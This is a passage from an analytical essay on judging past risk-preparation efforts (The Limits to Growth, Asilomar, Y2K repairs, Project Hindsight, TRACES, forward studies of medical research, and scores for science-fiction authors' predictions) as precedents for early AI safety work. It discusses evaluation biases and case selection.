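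Some efforts are still *undecided cases*, because the technology or danger they concern has not yet arrived. Norbert Wiener expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause an economic crisis far worse than the Great Depression. In 2013 MIRI called his concerns naive in retrospect, but conceded that what he feared might eventually happen.

Accuracy, influence and benefit are separate measures, and an effort can do well on one and badly on another. Arrhenius got the physics roughly right but had almost no influence. A warning can also do good by making its own forecast false. In his notes for *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick gave the example of disease outbreaks, where a prediction can lead people to prevent the outbreak. Such a warning would score badly if it were judged only on accuracy, even though it worked.

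The hardest choice concerns *counterfactual impact*, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the effort. Suppose a danger would cause a loss $L$ with probability $p_0$ if nobody prepared, and with probability $p_1$ if someone did. If preparing costs $C$, its expected net benefit is

$$(p_0 - p_1)L - C$$

The value of $p_0$ depends on what other people would have done. If someone else would have introduced the same safeguard three years later, the effort added only three years of protection. Assessments of Szilárd's secrecy campaign differ partly because the German bomb project might have failed anyway.

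Counterfactual impact can also give odd results when several people work on the same problem. Suppose two laboratories each introduce a safeguard, and either one would have prevented an accident. Removing only one safeguard changes nothing, so each laboratory has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they prevented the accident. An evaluator who assessed each laboratory separately would conclude that neither had done anything useful.

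### The Limits to Growth

Four researchers wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome using World3, a computer model built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) summarises the book's 12 scenarios for the years 1900 to 2100. In the best known, the "standard run", growth continues until resources run short, and then industry, food and population collapse. If the model starts with twice the resources, pollution causes the collapse instead. The model avoids collapse only if population, industry and resource use level off.

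Sinick's first verdict, which he sent to Luke Muehlhauser on 22 June 2013, was that there were several reasons to think the project was "a priori doomed to failure". The authors were all about 31 or younger, and two had not finished their doctorates. They also seemed to have missed the obvious point that people substitute other resources for scarce ones. Sinick counted the case as evidence against MIRI's forecasting work because MIRI's team was similarly young. He felt comfortable treating the investigation as complete.

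Muehlhauser wasn't satisfied. He asked whether the analysis had been wrong, and whether its authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. Without those answers, he wrote, there were only guesses about how age and prestige affect forecasting.

By 7 July Sinick had read most of the book and reversed his view. He found that it discusses substitution at length. It argues that pollution would keep growing even with unlimited resources, and that each further share of pollution costs more to remove than the last. Its core claim is that if resource use keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100. Sinick concluded that the book "doesn't look naive even in retrospect" and that less careful writers on the same subject had damaged its reputation.

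The world had not changed in those two weeks, but Sinick had switched from judging a famous prophecy of doom to judging what four people had actually written. His second framing has a weakness too, because nobody can test a conditional claim about 2100 for a long time, and the authors' caution also makes it hard to refute.

Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted the data best. Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of World3 with data available in 2019, and reports in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that all four fitted closely. The scenario that ends in a stable world fitted worst, and the two that fitted best were one with double the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with unprecedented technological innovation,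 which ends in a moderate decline.

Herrington called the close fit a testament to the model's accuracy. The fit is impressive for a model of the whole world, but it is little evidence of whether a collapse is coming. For several variables, the scenarios don't diverge significantly until after 2020, so she could not use the data to distinguish between her two best-fitting scenarios. In June 2013, Sinick had passed on a similar warning from Vipul Naik that modellers design their models to do well in the near term, so early success is weak evidence about later predictions.

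Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model to match about 50 years of data. They varied 35 of its parameters and cut the overall error by 18% compared with the standard run. The adjusted model still produces a collapse from lack of resources between 2024 and 2030. They warn that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that the model's equations may not hold once a collapse begins.

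Some of the new values are hard to take literally. The average lifetime of industrial capital rose from 2 years to about 15, and labour-force participation was 102%. The fit for human welfare got worse. Nebel and colleagues also found that, before any adjustment, the standard run fit the data slightly better than the scenario with double the resources, contrary to Herrington's result. They weighted some variables more heavily than others, so which scenario seems on track depends partly on how the evaluator measures fit.

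The predicted collapse is now close enough to check. The Seneca Effect's *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* notes that the adjusted model implies a significant slump by 2025, and that recent motor vehicle production does not match the model's industrial curve. One industry can't settle the matter, but if the slump still hasn't come by 2030, the adjusted model will be hard to defend as a forecast. That would not refute the book's own claim, since the book never presented its scenarios as predictions.

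Whether the book counts as useful depends on whether it is judged by its influence or its side benefits. Nebel and colleagues say the world largely ignored its warnings, so it failed if its aim was to change course. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) lists long-standing objections to World3, including its neglect of markets and innovation and its sensitivity to small changes. It also credits the model with opening the way for later sustainability research.

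### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's group at Stanford made a DNA molecule that included genes from a tumour virus. They planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but Berg stopped after another scientist objected. In 1974, a committee he chaired called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and journalists, and agreed on safety guidelines that would let the work resume.

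People who cite Asilomar as successful self-regulation have good evidence. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that scientists universally observed the halt. The National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence about the danger accumulated. Grace also notes that we should expect such success, because people pick out these actions afterwards for their importance. Asilomar may have included other initiatives that had no effect and are no longer counted as part of it.

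If the aim was to avert harm from new organisms, Asilomar achieved almost nothing, because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent. The precautions could still have been reasonable, since many who urged them thought harm was unlikely, and a small chance of catastrophe can justify a large effort. Scientists still disagree about whether their colleagues should have realised in 1975 how small the danger was. James Watson, who had signed the call for a halt, soon changed his mind and voted against the organisers' statement at the conference.

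Asilomar can also be judged by whether its precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, though the weakened *E. coli* developed for safety was hardier than scientists believed. In her example, organisms escape about once a month. Halving that rate halves the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it delays the disaster by only about a month.

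Asilomar had mixed side effects. Many researchers had entered the field without training in handling microbes, and it forced them to learn laboratory safety. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that worry about engineered weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which are likely still more effective.

The conference also helped scientists avoid federal regulation. Berg considers this a benefit, and he attributes the meeting's success to its focus on questions that technical experts could answer. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, see the same focus as a flaw. They draw on long-standing criticism that the organisers narrowed the debate to containment, left out wider social questions and let those with most to gain from the research set the agenda. They mainly criticise a 2017 meeting at Asilomar, which produced principles for AI and, they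 think, repeated the mistake. Many of the organisers attended a meeting 25 years after the original conference, where participants agreed that the old model was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial interests had become so strong.

Blue and Hogan dispute whether a small group of experts should have written the rules, not whether scientists followed them, so more evidence about laboratory accidents would not settle the argument. MIRI also leaves open whether avoiding regulation was good for society, since that depends on whether such research is better left unregulated.

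Asilomar is a doubtful precedent for work done decades ahead. Baltimore recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology long in advance.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* gives estimates of about $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending on preparations. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which is what one would expect whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary. As Investment Executive's *The Y2K bug* complained, the people who had raised the alarm could claim to be right either way.

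The countries that spent little on repairs offered a way to test this. In 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that officials warned travellers to avoid Italy and Russia. The breakdowns did not happen, and The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* took this as evidence that the scare may have been partly a con. The managers who had run the repairs were puzzled too. "That question is plaguing all of us," said Maggie Parent of Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a press report that the Cult Education Institute reposted.

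The usual reply is that the low spenders had less to lose. When the research company IDC claimed that hype had cost the world $70 billion, the chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that IDC had relied on countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers (Barton, New Zealand Herald). The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) added that people in those countries were more used to coping when things went wrong.

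This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose faulty programs would cause 100 serious failures in a heavily computerised country and 5 in a less computerised one. If the first country makes repairs that prevent 95 failures, both will report 5, and the repairs will look useless. But both would also report 5 if the faults would have caused only 5 failures in each country even without repairs. The comparison is informative only between places that depended equally on computers and prepared differently.

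Italy is the hardest case for defenders of the Y2K repairs to explain, because it was a rich country that reportedly spent far less than its neighbours and came through unscathed. Some failures may have stayed hidden. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to report their problems. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, blamed its inaccurate predictions partly on poor information about how dependent and how well prepared other countries were. Low spenders may also have benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. These explanations are plausible, but the committee and its chairman offered theirs after the prediction had failed.

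Other defences are weaker. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Representative Stephen Horn argued that the US government's $8 billion was well spent because private firms had spent heavily too, and their boards would not have tolerated waste. But the boards had heard the same warnings, and a director who spent as much as everyone else was unlikely to be blamed. USINFO (2000) reported the International Y2K Cooperation Center's announcement that the work had averted a crisis, but the centre existed to organise that work.

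Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, judged most of the spending unproductive or misdirected. He thinks the best policy in most cases was to "fix on failure", dealing with faults as they appeared. He compares repairing systems in advance with repairing them later, whereas defenders of the advance repairs often seem to compare them with doing nothing.

Both sides could be right. Suppose repairs to critical systems cost $50 billion and prevented $400 billion of damage, while all other repairs cost $350 billion and prevented $30 billion. Nearly 90% of the money would have gone to repairs that were not worth their cost, yet the effort as a whole would have prevented $430 billion of damage for $400 billion. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether we judge the whole programme or the typical repair. Slate found no government, private or academic body that had later examined whether the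 money was well spent, so the true figures remain unknown.

### One case, several verdicts

| Case | Framing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | The popular prophecy of an early collapse | Failed |
| | The book's own conditional claim about the years to 2100 | Undecided |
| | Getting the world to change course | Failed |
| | Starting a line of research | Succeeded |
| Asilomar | Getting scientists to follow common rules | Succeeded |
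| | Averting harm from new organisms | Almost nothing to avert |
| | Making laboratories safer | Succeeded |
| | Giving the public a say | Failed |
| Year 2000 repairs | Compared with never fixing the faults | Probably useful, by an unknown amount |
| | Compared with fixing faults as they appeared | Mostly wasted, if Quiggin is right |
| | Forecasts for countries that had prepared little | Wrong |

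Without misstating a fact, a writer could count all three cases as successes or none of them, depending on whether they gave each case its most favorable or its harshest framing.

### Judging with the ending in view

People who know how a case ended are bad at reconstructing how it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975. He gave people descriptions of little-known events with several possible outcomes and told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than people who had been told nothing did, even when the report was false. They were largely unaware that the report had influenced them, and overestimated how much they would have foreseen without it.

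Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related error, *outcome bias*, in 1988. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision had turned out well. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected theirs.

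Outcome bias and hindsight bias both make precautions look worse than they were. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 30 units if it were. A precaution costing 1 unit would prevent the loss entirely. The expected net benefit is 0.1 × 30 − 1, or 2 units, so the precaution is a good decision. But nine times out of ten the danger never appears, and someone who judges by the outcome calls the money wasted. Hindsight bias can then make that judgment look rigorous. If the evaluator now thinks sensible people would have put the chance at 2%, the expected net benefit falls to −0.4 units, and the decision looks wrong from the start.

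When Sinick first dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, he wrote that there might be "an element of hindsight bias here". All his reasons concerned things that people could have known in 1972, such as the authors' ages, but he went looking for them after hearing that the book had failed. Noticing the risk did not prevent the bias, and he changed his mind only when he read what the authors had written.

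Evaluators could copy that part of his method by reading the original documents and judging the decision before they learn the outcome. This is nearly impossible for famous cases, since everyone knows how they ended, but it should work for obscure ones. Asking today's experts whether their predecessors were reasonable is a poor substitute because, as Grace points out about Asilomar, scientists have mostly gained discoveries since 1975, and there is little reason to think they have become better at judging risk.

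### What can be settled beforehand

An evaluator can choose several parts of the framing before looking at any outcomes. The unit could be a single grant or project, and the aim could be the one stated in its proposal. The evaluator could judge the work 20 and 40 years after it began, since the Ford Foundation's think tank would have looked like a failure at a single early date. Scoring accuracy, influence and benefit separately would prevent anyone from switching between them later. None of these choices is the only correct one, but making them early stops the evaluator from fitting them to the result.

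An evaluator can choose the counterfactual beforehand, for example by deciding to compare the year 2000 repairs with fixing faults as they appeared, but still has to estimate how much damage those faults would have done. That is a question of fact, and better evidence could narrow the range of answers. Comparing firms that had prepared with similar firms in the same country that had not would have been a good start.

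Berg and his critics could agree on everything that happened at Asilomar and still disagree about whether it counts as useful. Evidence can't settle whether scientists' freedom from regulation was a benefit, how much weight the public's exclusion deserves, or how many wasted precautions are acceptable to prevent one disaster. Evaluators can state a position on these questions in advance, which prevents them from picking whichever answer suits their conclusion, but people with different values will have no reason to accept the resulting score.

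## Studies that trace back from successes and studies that follow research forward

An evaluator who has set the rules for judging cases must still choose the cases. A backward study starts from successes and looks for the earlier work behind them, while a forward study starts from earlier work and finds out what became of it. Researchers have done both kinds of study on military and medical research since the 1960s, often to settle whether research with no practical aim is worth funding. Early AI safety work raises a similar question, because its funders also have to pay long before anyone can point to a use. The studies' answers range from 0.3% to 70%, largely because the researchers differed in how they chose what to examine.

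### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know what it was getting for its research money. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) compared new weapons systems with systems of similar function from 10 to 20 years earlier. It concluded that the improvement came from many small innovations working together, only 10% of which existed when engineers designed the older systems.

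*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams of specialists examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a torpedo and a howitzer. For each system, they looked for technology that its predecessor had lacked and traced it back to "events", each consisting of a novel idea and the scientific or engineering work that first tested it. The teams spent about three months on each system, considered only work done since the Second World War, and found 710 events.

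Sherwin and Isenson reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the 710 events. Undirected science, meaning research that aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3%, or about two events.

The main criticism is that a study that starts in 1945 and looks at weapons of the 1950s and 1960s will miss much of the undirected research behind them. According to the final report, some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem. Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged this limit, writing that their results did not call undirected science into question over 50 years or more. They thought it mostly reached engineers as settled theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses.

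The comparison with predecessors removed even more of the older science. A new missile and the one it replaced both depend on Newton's laws, so Newton's laws explain none of the difference between them. Counting events also gave every event the same weight, although the final report acknowledges that undirected research was comparatively valuable when it did succeed, as in solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons.

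To check whether the method was repeatable, the department had two teams study the same torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's. The two teams' breakdowns by funding source and type of laboratory were essentially the same. This agreement suggests that the teams were competent, but teams that use the same time window will miss the same early work.

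They will also depend on the same records. The team that studied Minuteman II noticed that companies were usually happy to supply reports of their own contributions, while government laboratories had often lost the relevant staff and had less reason to search their files. So the recall ratio can differ between groups even in a professional study with access to the archives.

The department had an interest in defending its research budget. It estimated that industry and other federal agencies had paid for about 40% of research in the relevant fields, but that 95% of the knowledge used in its weapons came from research it had directly or indirectly supported. It concluded that it would have to keep asking for money. The comparison was bound to favour the department, because it counted only uses in weapons and much of the other research had different purposes.

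### TRACES

Scientists and officials argued over a preview of Hindsight in 1966. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, then sponsored its own study. The IIT Research Institute carried it out and published it as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968).

"Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science" (TRACES) charted the main research and development events behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping molecules in a frozen gas). It went as far back as the 1850s and classed about 70% of the events as research without a practical mission. Such research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

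Judging by the figures, the longer window in TRACES doesn't explain the whole difference from Hindsight. Between 75% and 80% of the TRACES events without a practical mission had already happened 15 to 20 years before the innovation. Suppose a shorter window had removed 80% of them and none of the other events. Of every 100 events, 14 of the 70 without a mission would remain, along with the other 30. Research without a mission would still make up 32% of the remaining events, about a hundred times Hindsight's figure.

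Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of innovations. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are tools for scientists, so their origins in pure science are unsurprising. Some may also come from classification. Hindsight's final report counted research as undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. A physicist's curiosity-driven research on a Navy grant could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and as free of any mission in TRACES.

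The main objection to TRACES is that its sample of five innovations is very small and was not random. A sponsor who wanted a different answer could have chosen other kinds of innovations, such as kitchen appliances.

### The papers behind ten medical advances

In 1976 the medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to heart and lung medicine. They started from ten leading clinical advances and identified the published articles essential to each. Unlike Hindsight, they did not use a cut-off date. They judged that 41% of these key articles had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62% reported basic research.

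If 62% of the articles were basic research but only 41% lacked a clinical aim, then at least 21% were basic research by people who did have one, such as a laboratory scientist studying how blood clots in the hope of preventing strokes. Someone defending pure curiosity should therefore cite the 41%, but Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) used the more impressive 62% when it described how funders relied on the work.

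Comroe and Dripps were defending their own profession's funding. They called their article "Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science", and funders often cited it to defend that support. During the 1990s, British research councils raised basic research from 42% to 61% of their civil research spending, although it would be hard to show that the article caused this.

Jonathan Grant and colleagues later tried to repeat the work. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, an article that questions animal experiments, quotes their conclusion that the original was "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Using a revised method based on publication data, Grant's team classed between 2% and 21% of the research as basic. A separate study of the papers behind clinical guidelines classed 8% as basic. Grant's team compared these results with the 41%, but the proper comparison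 is with the 62%, which makes the disagreement larger.

### Why a share of successes is not a success rate

All three studies produced results that suited the people who paid for them or carried them out. This could have happened without dishonesty, because the choice of successes, the time window and the definition of an event could each change the result considerably. But even a perfect study that traced back from successes could not show a funder what share of research proves useful.

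Hindsight and TRACES estimated how much of the useful research was undirected. A funder needs to know how much of the undirected research was useful. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{useful} \mid \text{undirected}) = \frac{P(\text{undirected} \mid \text{useful}) \times P(\text{useful})}{P(\text{undirected})}$$

Tracing back from successes gives only the first term on the right. Estimating the other two requires counting all the research, including work that did not succeed.

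Suppose a study traces back from 100 useful projects and finds that 70 were undirected and 30 were directed. This split doesn't show which kind of research succeeded more often, because that depends on how many projects of each kind were tried. If there were 7,000 undirected projects and 600 directed ones in total, the success rates were 1% and 5%, so directed research was more likely to succeed despite supplying fewer of the successes. If there were 700 undirected projects and 3,000 directed ones, the rates were 10% and 1%.

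The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged in its final report that "only successes were studied", that there was no control group, and that nobody had investigated the research that went unused. It defended this by pointing out that failure is hard to define. For example, the Navaho missile never entered service but was an exceptionally rich source of technology for other projects, and a disproved hypothesis can be as valuable as a confirmed one.

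Even so, the final report sometimes draws conclusions that require the missing data. It argues that because other management styles appeared less often among the successes, their failure rate must have been at least slightly higher. But a style could be rare among the successes because few projects had tried it.

One comparison in the final report is sounder because it uses funding as a rough denominator. Universities, companies and the military's own laboratories each produced a share of events within a few percentage points of their share of applied research funds, so none of the three seemed more efficient than the others. A similar comparison for undirected science would have to include its share of the budget and allow enough time for the results to arrive.

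### Following 101 promises forward

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003) instead followed research forward in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*. They found 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic-science journals, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They then checked what had come of each promise by October 2002.

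| Stage reached | Number | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one trial with favourable results | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Extensive clinical use | 1 | 1% |

The one in extensive use was ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs. The rates are imprecise because there were so few successes. A 95% confidence interval for the licensing rate runs from about 2% to 11%.

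Because the list includes the failures, it also allows fair comparisons between groups. Findings with an author from industry reached human trials about eight times as fast, although companies may have picked the findings that were already closest to use. Lovell-Badge (2013) calculated in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics* that 12 of the 64 findings from animal studies led to a favourable trial, as did 7 of the 37 others, a rate of 19% in both groups. Collecting more key articles would not have allowed Comroe and Dripps to make such a comparison.

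Studies that follow research forward still have to select which papers to follow. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues screened 25,190 articles, of which 562 contained words such as "therapy", "vaccine" or "clinical". They kept the 101 whose abstracts described a clear clinical promise, and left out articles about diagnosis or the mechanisms of disease. Lovell-Badge points out that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA would not have qualified. William Crowley, commenting on the study, noted that it also missed articles in the same journals on cloning growth hormone, which led to successful treatments.

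The 5% is a success rate for explicit promises that reached a leading journal. It excludes work that failed before publication, so it is probably too high as a guide to medical research in general. Leaving out foundational work like Watson and Crick's biases the rate downward. Early AI safety research includes both explicit promises of a specific safeguard and foundational work that only tried to make a problem clearer.

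Crowley also divided the one widely used treatment by the roughly 25,000 articles screened and got 0.004%. Campaigners against animal experiments then claimed that only 0.004% of such experiments directly benefit human health. But nobody had checked what became of the other 25,089 articles, and many of them did not involve animals. Counting unexamined articles as failures is the opposite of Hindsight's mistake, and it produced an even smaller number.

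The verdicts also depended on when the study stopped. Lovell-Badge, writing for a group that supports animal research, found that a rotavirus vaccine and a drug for sleeping sickness had succeeded after the cut-off. By his count, 7 of the 101 findings had led to a licensed treatment by 2013 and 2 to a widely used one. Seven is a minimum, because the original article gave too little detail for him to check the 74 findings that had reached no trial.

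It is hard to tell from successes alone how long a study should follow research forward. Respectful Insolence's *the life cycle of translational research* (2008) discusses a companion study in which Ioannidis and colleagues worked backwards from highly cited treatments. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* gives a median of 24 years between a basic discovery and the first highly cited human study, when one follows at all. A 20-year follow-up would therefore seem to miss more than half the successes, but the 24 years can begin long before anyone makes an explicit promise, and the 2003 study found that a technology with no human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later.

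A record of what people abandoned can also show whether they abandoned the right things. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments that researchers had tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the rest. Someone who looked only at the treatments in human trials might assume they had been the most promising.

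### Newer forward studies

In *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, Waters and Prasad (2021) used looser inclusion criteria and found a much higher success rate. They searched for cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough" or "landmark" and described a therapy still at the experimental stage. After a median of 15 years, doctors had adopted the therapies in 17 of the 88 articles, or 19%. Only eight articles, or 9%, described a therapy that had improved overall survival, by a median of 2.8 months.

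The rule admitted reviews and commentaries, some of which appeared when success was almost certain. Five of the 17 successes came within a year of the article, including the stomach-tumour drug imatinib and a vaccine against cervical cancer. Without those five, the rate falls to 12 out of 83, or 14%. Waters and Prasad were also generous in matching articles to successes. They credited a 2007 article on immunotherapy for a cancer of the lung lining with the later adoption of bevacizumab, a drug that works mainly by restricting a tumour's blood supply. On the other hand, they counted every therapy that doctors had not yet adopted as a failure, although some may still succeed.

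*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) covers the roughly 2.4 million articles that clinical journals published between 2011 and 2020, rather than a hand-picked set of promising ones. It compares them with the references in UpToDate, an online guide that over a million clinicians use while treating patients. Depending on the specialty, UpToDate cited between 0.4% and 2.4% of the articles.

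Their data make it possible to look in both directions at once:

| Kind of article | Share of the articles UpToDate cited | Share of this kind that UpToDate cited |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports (median specialty in the first column, all 18 in the second) | 7.1% | 0.8% |
| Phase III trials in paediatrics journals | 0.3% | 16.7% |

A phase III trial is a large final test of a treatment, while a case report describes one patient or a few. Someone who traced UpToDate's references back would conclude that case reports matter more than 20 times as much as these trials, but following the articles forward shows that each trial was about 20 times as likely to be cited as a case report. Case reports make up more of the references because journals publish so many of them, over 400,000 in the period. The paediatrics figure rests on only 48 trials, and in half the specialties UpToDate cited fewer than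 one phase III trial in ten. In general medicine, however, it cited 36%, an even higher share than in paediatrics.

A citation in UpToDate is a modest standard of usefulness. An article can be cited for showing that a treatment doesn't work, which is useful, or for repeating what doctors already knew, which is less useful. Abdalla and colleagues could measure what reached clinicians but not how much patients benefited.

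### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The economist Tyler Cowen once asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against choosing only those famous for having been right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes trying to answer Cowen by asking the research firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction.

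Arb gathered 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction, left their fiction out, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. It marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Karnofsky's main results cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

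| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Correct, leaving out ambiguous | Same, for difficult predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to read documents and look at photographs. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

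Arb sampled widely within each author's work, so its sample includes embarrassing predictions as well as impressive ones. But the three authors are on the list because they are famous. Karnofsky argues that this introduces little bias, since they became famous for entertaining fiction rather than for accurate predictions. That is mostly fair, though Clarke's reputation also owes something to his early proposal for communications satellites. Relying on digitised texts could add another bias if people are quicker to digitise essays that have aged well.

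The scores are also less exact than they look. The three authors' combined success rate would be 37% if all the ambiguous predictions were counted as wrong and 52% if they were all counted as right. Most predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each undated one the average time horizon of its author's dated predictions. The scorers rated difficulty decades later, when it is hard to ignore which predictions came true.

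Karnofsky thought the record looked "fine", but he had already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he conceded that there is no clear benchmark for a good score. Two other papers he mentions found accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but these rates mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were. He thinks forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention even if they are no better than Asimov's, and that they probably are better because people have put far more work into them.

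Arb's results bear on whether to listen to forecasts. A funder cannot use them to estimate how often preparation helps, because Arb did not check whether anyone acted on the predictions or gained from them.

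## Searches for precedents that resemble early AI safety work

Studies that follow research forward can produce a real success rate, but research on a promising drug has little in common with proving theorems about machines that nobody has built. A few people have instead tried to identify what was unusual about early AI safety work and then looked for past efforts that shared those features.

### Berger's criteria

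In 2015 Katja Grace wanted to judge how closely the Asilomar conference resembled preparations for advanced AI. She asked Alexander Berger, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, what made such preparations look unpromising to him. Afterward, she chose six features and checked Asilomar against each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Did Asilomar meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The danger is unlike earlier problems | Partly |
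| Low scientific concern | Few respected scientists are worried | No |
| Complex prediction | The forecast is more complicated than the basic physics of climate change | Yes |
| Specific solution | The work is of little use if the danger never appears | Mostly |
| Little feedback | People get one attempt, with few chances to learn from mistakes | Mostly |
| Early action | Work begins at least 15 years before the expected danger | No |

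The scientists who called for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments were among the most eminent in their field, whereas AI researchers in 2015 rarely led work on AI risk. The Asilomar conference differed most from AI safety work in its timing, because it dealt with experiments that people were ready to do.

Berger's third criterion excludes Arrhenius's calculation, the precedent that defenders like best, because it was the basic physics of climate change.

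The criteria describe an effort's circumstances, not its result, so a search based on them doesn't have to select efforts by outcome. But the criteria began as one person's reasons for doubt, and nobody had shown that efforts with these features fail more often than others.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, studies what to expect from advanced AI. Its *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) describes a later search guided by the same six features. The group started from the suggestion that very few successful efforts have all these features, and asked whether that is because such efforts tend to fail or because people seldom make them. Three known successes could come from 6 attempts with a 50% success rate or from 300 attempts with a 1% success rate. Only the lower rate would justify pessimism about AI safety.

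Any list of six demanding criteria will also exclude nearly everything. Suppose people have made 100,000 efforts to reduce risks, half of them succeeded, and each criterion fits a fifth of the efforts, independently of the other criteria and of success. Then about six efforts (100,000 × 0.2⁶) meet all the criteria, and about three of those succeeded. Successes that meet all the criteria would be very rare even though the criteria made no difference to the chance of success.

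The criteria are not independent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses David Collingridge's dilemma, in which people know too little to manage a new technology's risks early on, and by the time they know enough, those who benefit from the technology obstruct control. Early efforts will therefore tend to lack feedback too, so more efforts will meet both criteria than the multiplication implies. The dilemma is also a reason to start early despite the lack of feedback, since people who wait for knowledge may no longer be able to act on it.

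AI Impacts described four examples that fitted fairly well. Three were actions by Leó Szilárd: his patent, his secrecy campaign and the letter he wrote with Einstein. The fourth was *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined nuclear weapons. Wells wrote it 18 years before the discovery of the neutron, and the bombs in it burn indefinitely, leaving old battlefields uninhabitable. AI Impacts called it a moderately good example, because people write novels for many reasons and Wells may not have meant to reduce the danger. The four examples are closer to one precedent than to four, because they all concern the same weapon and Szilárd had read Wells's novel before he thought of the chain reaction.

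Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for a different kind of effort, in which private actors coordinated to reduce a danger with little government involvement. It found only six cases somewhat similar to AI development, including the familiar examples of the physicists' actions in 1939 and Asilomar. Such efforts seemed more likely to occur when the risk was salient, the field was small and credentialed scientists supported them.

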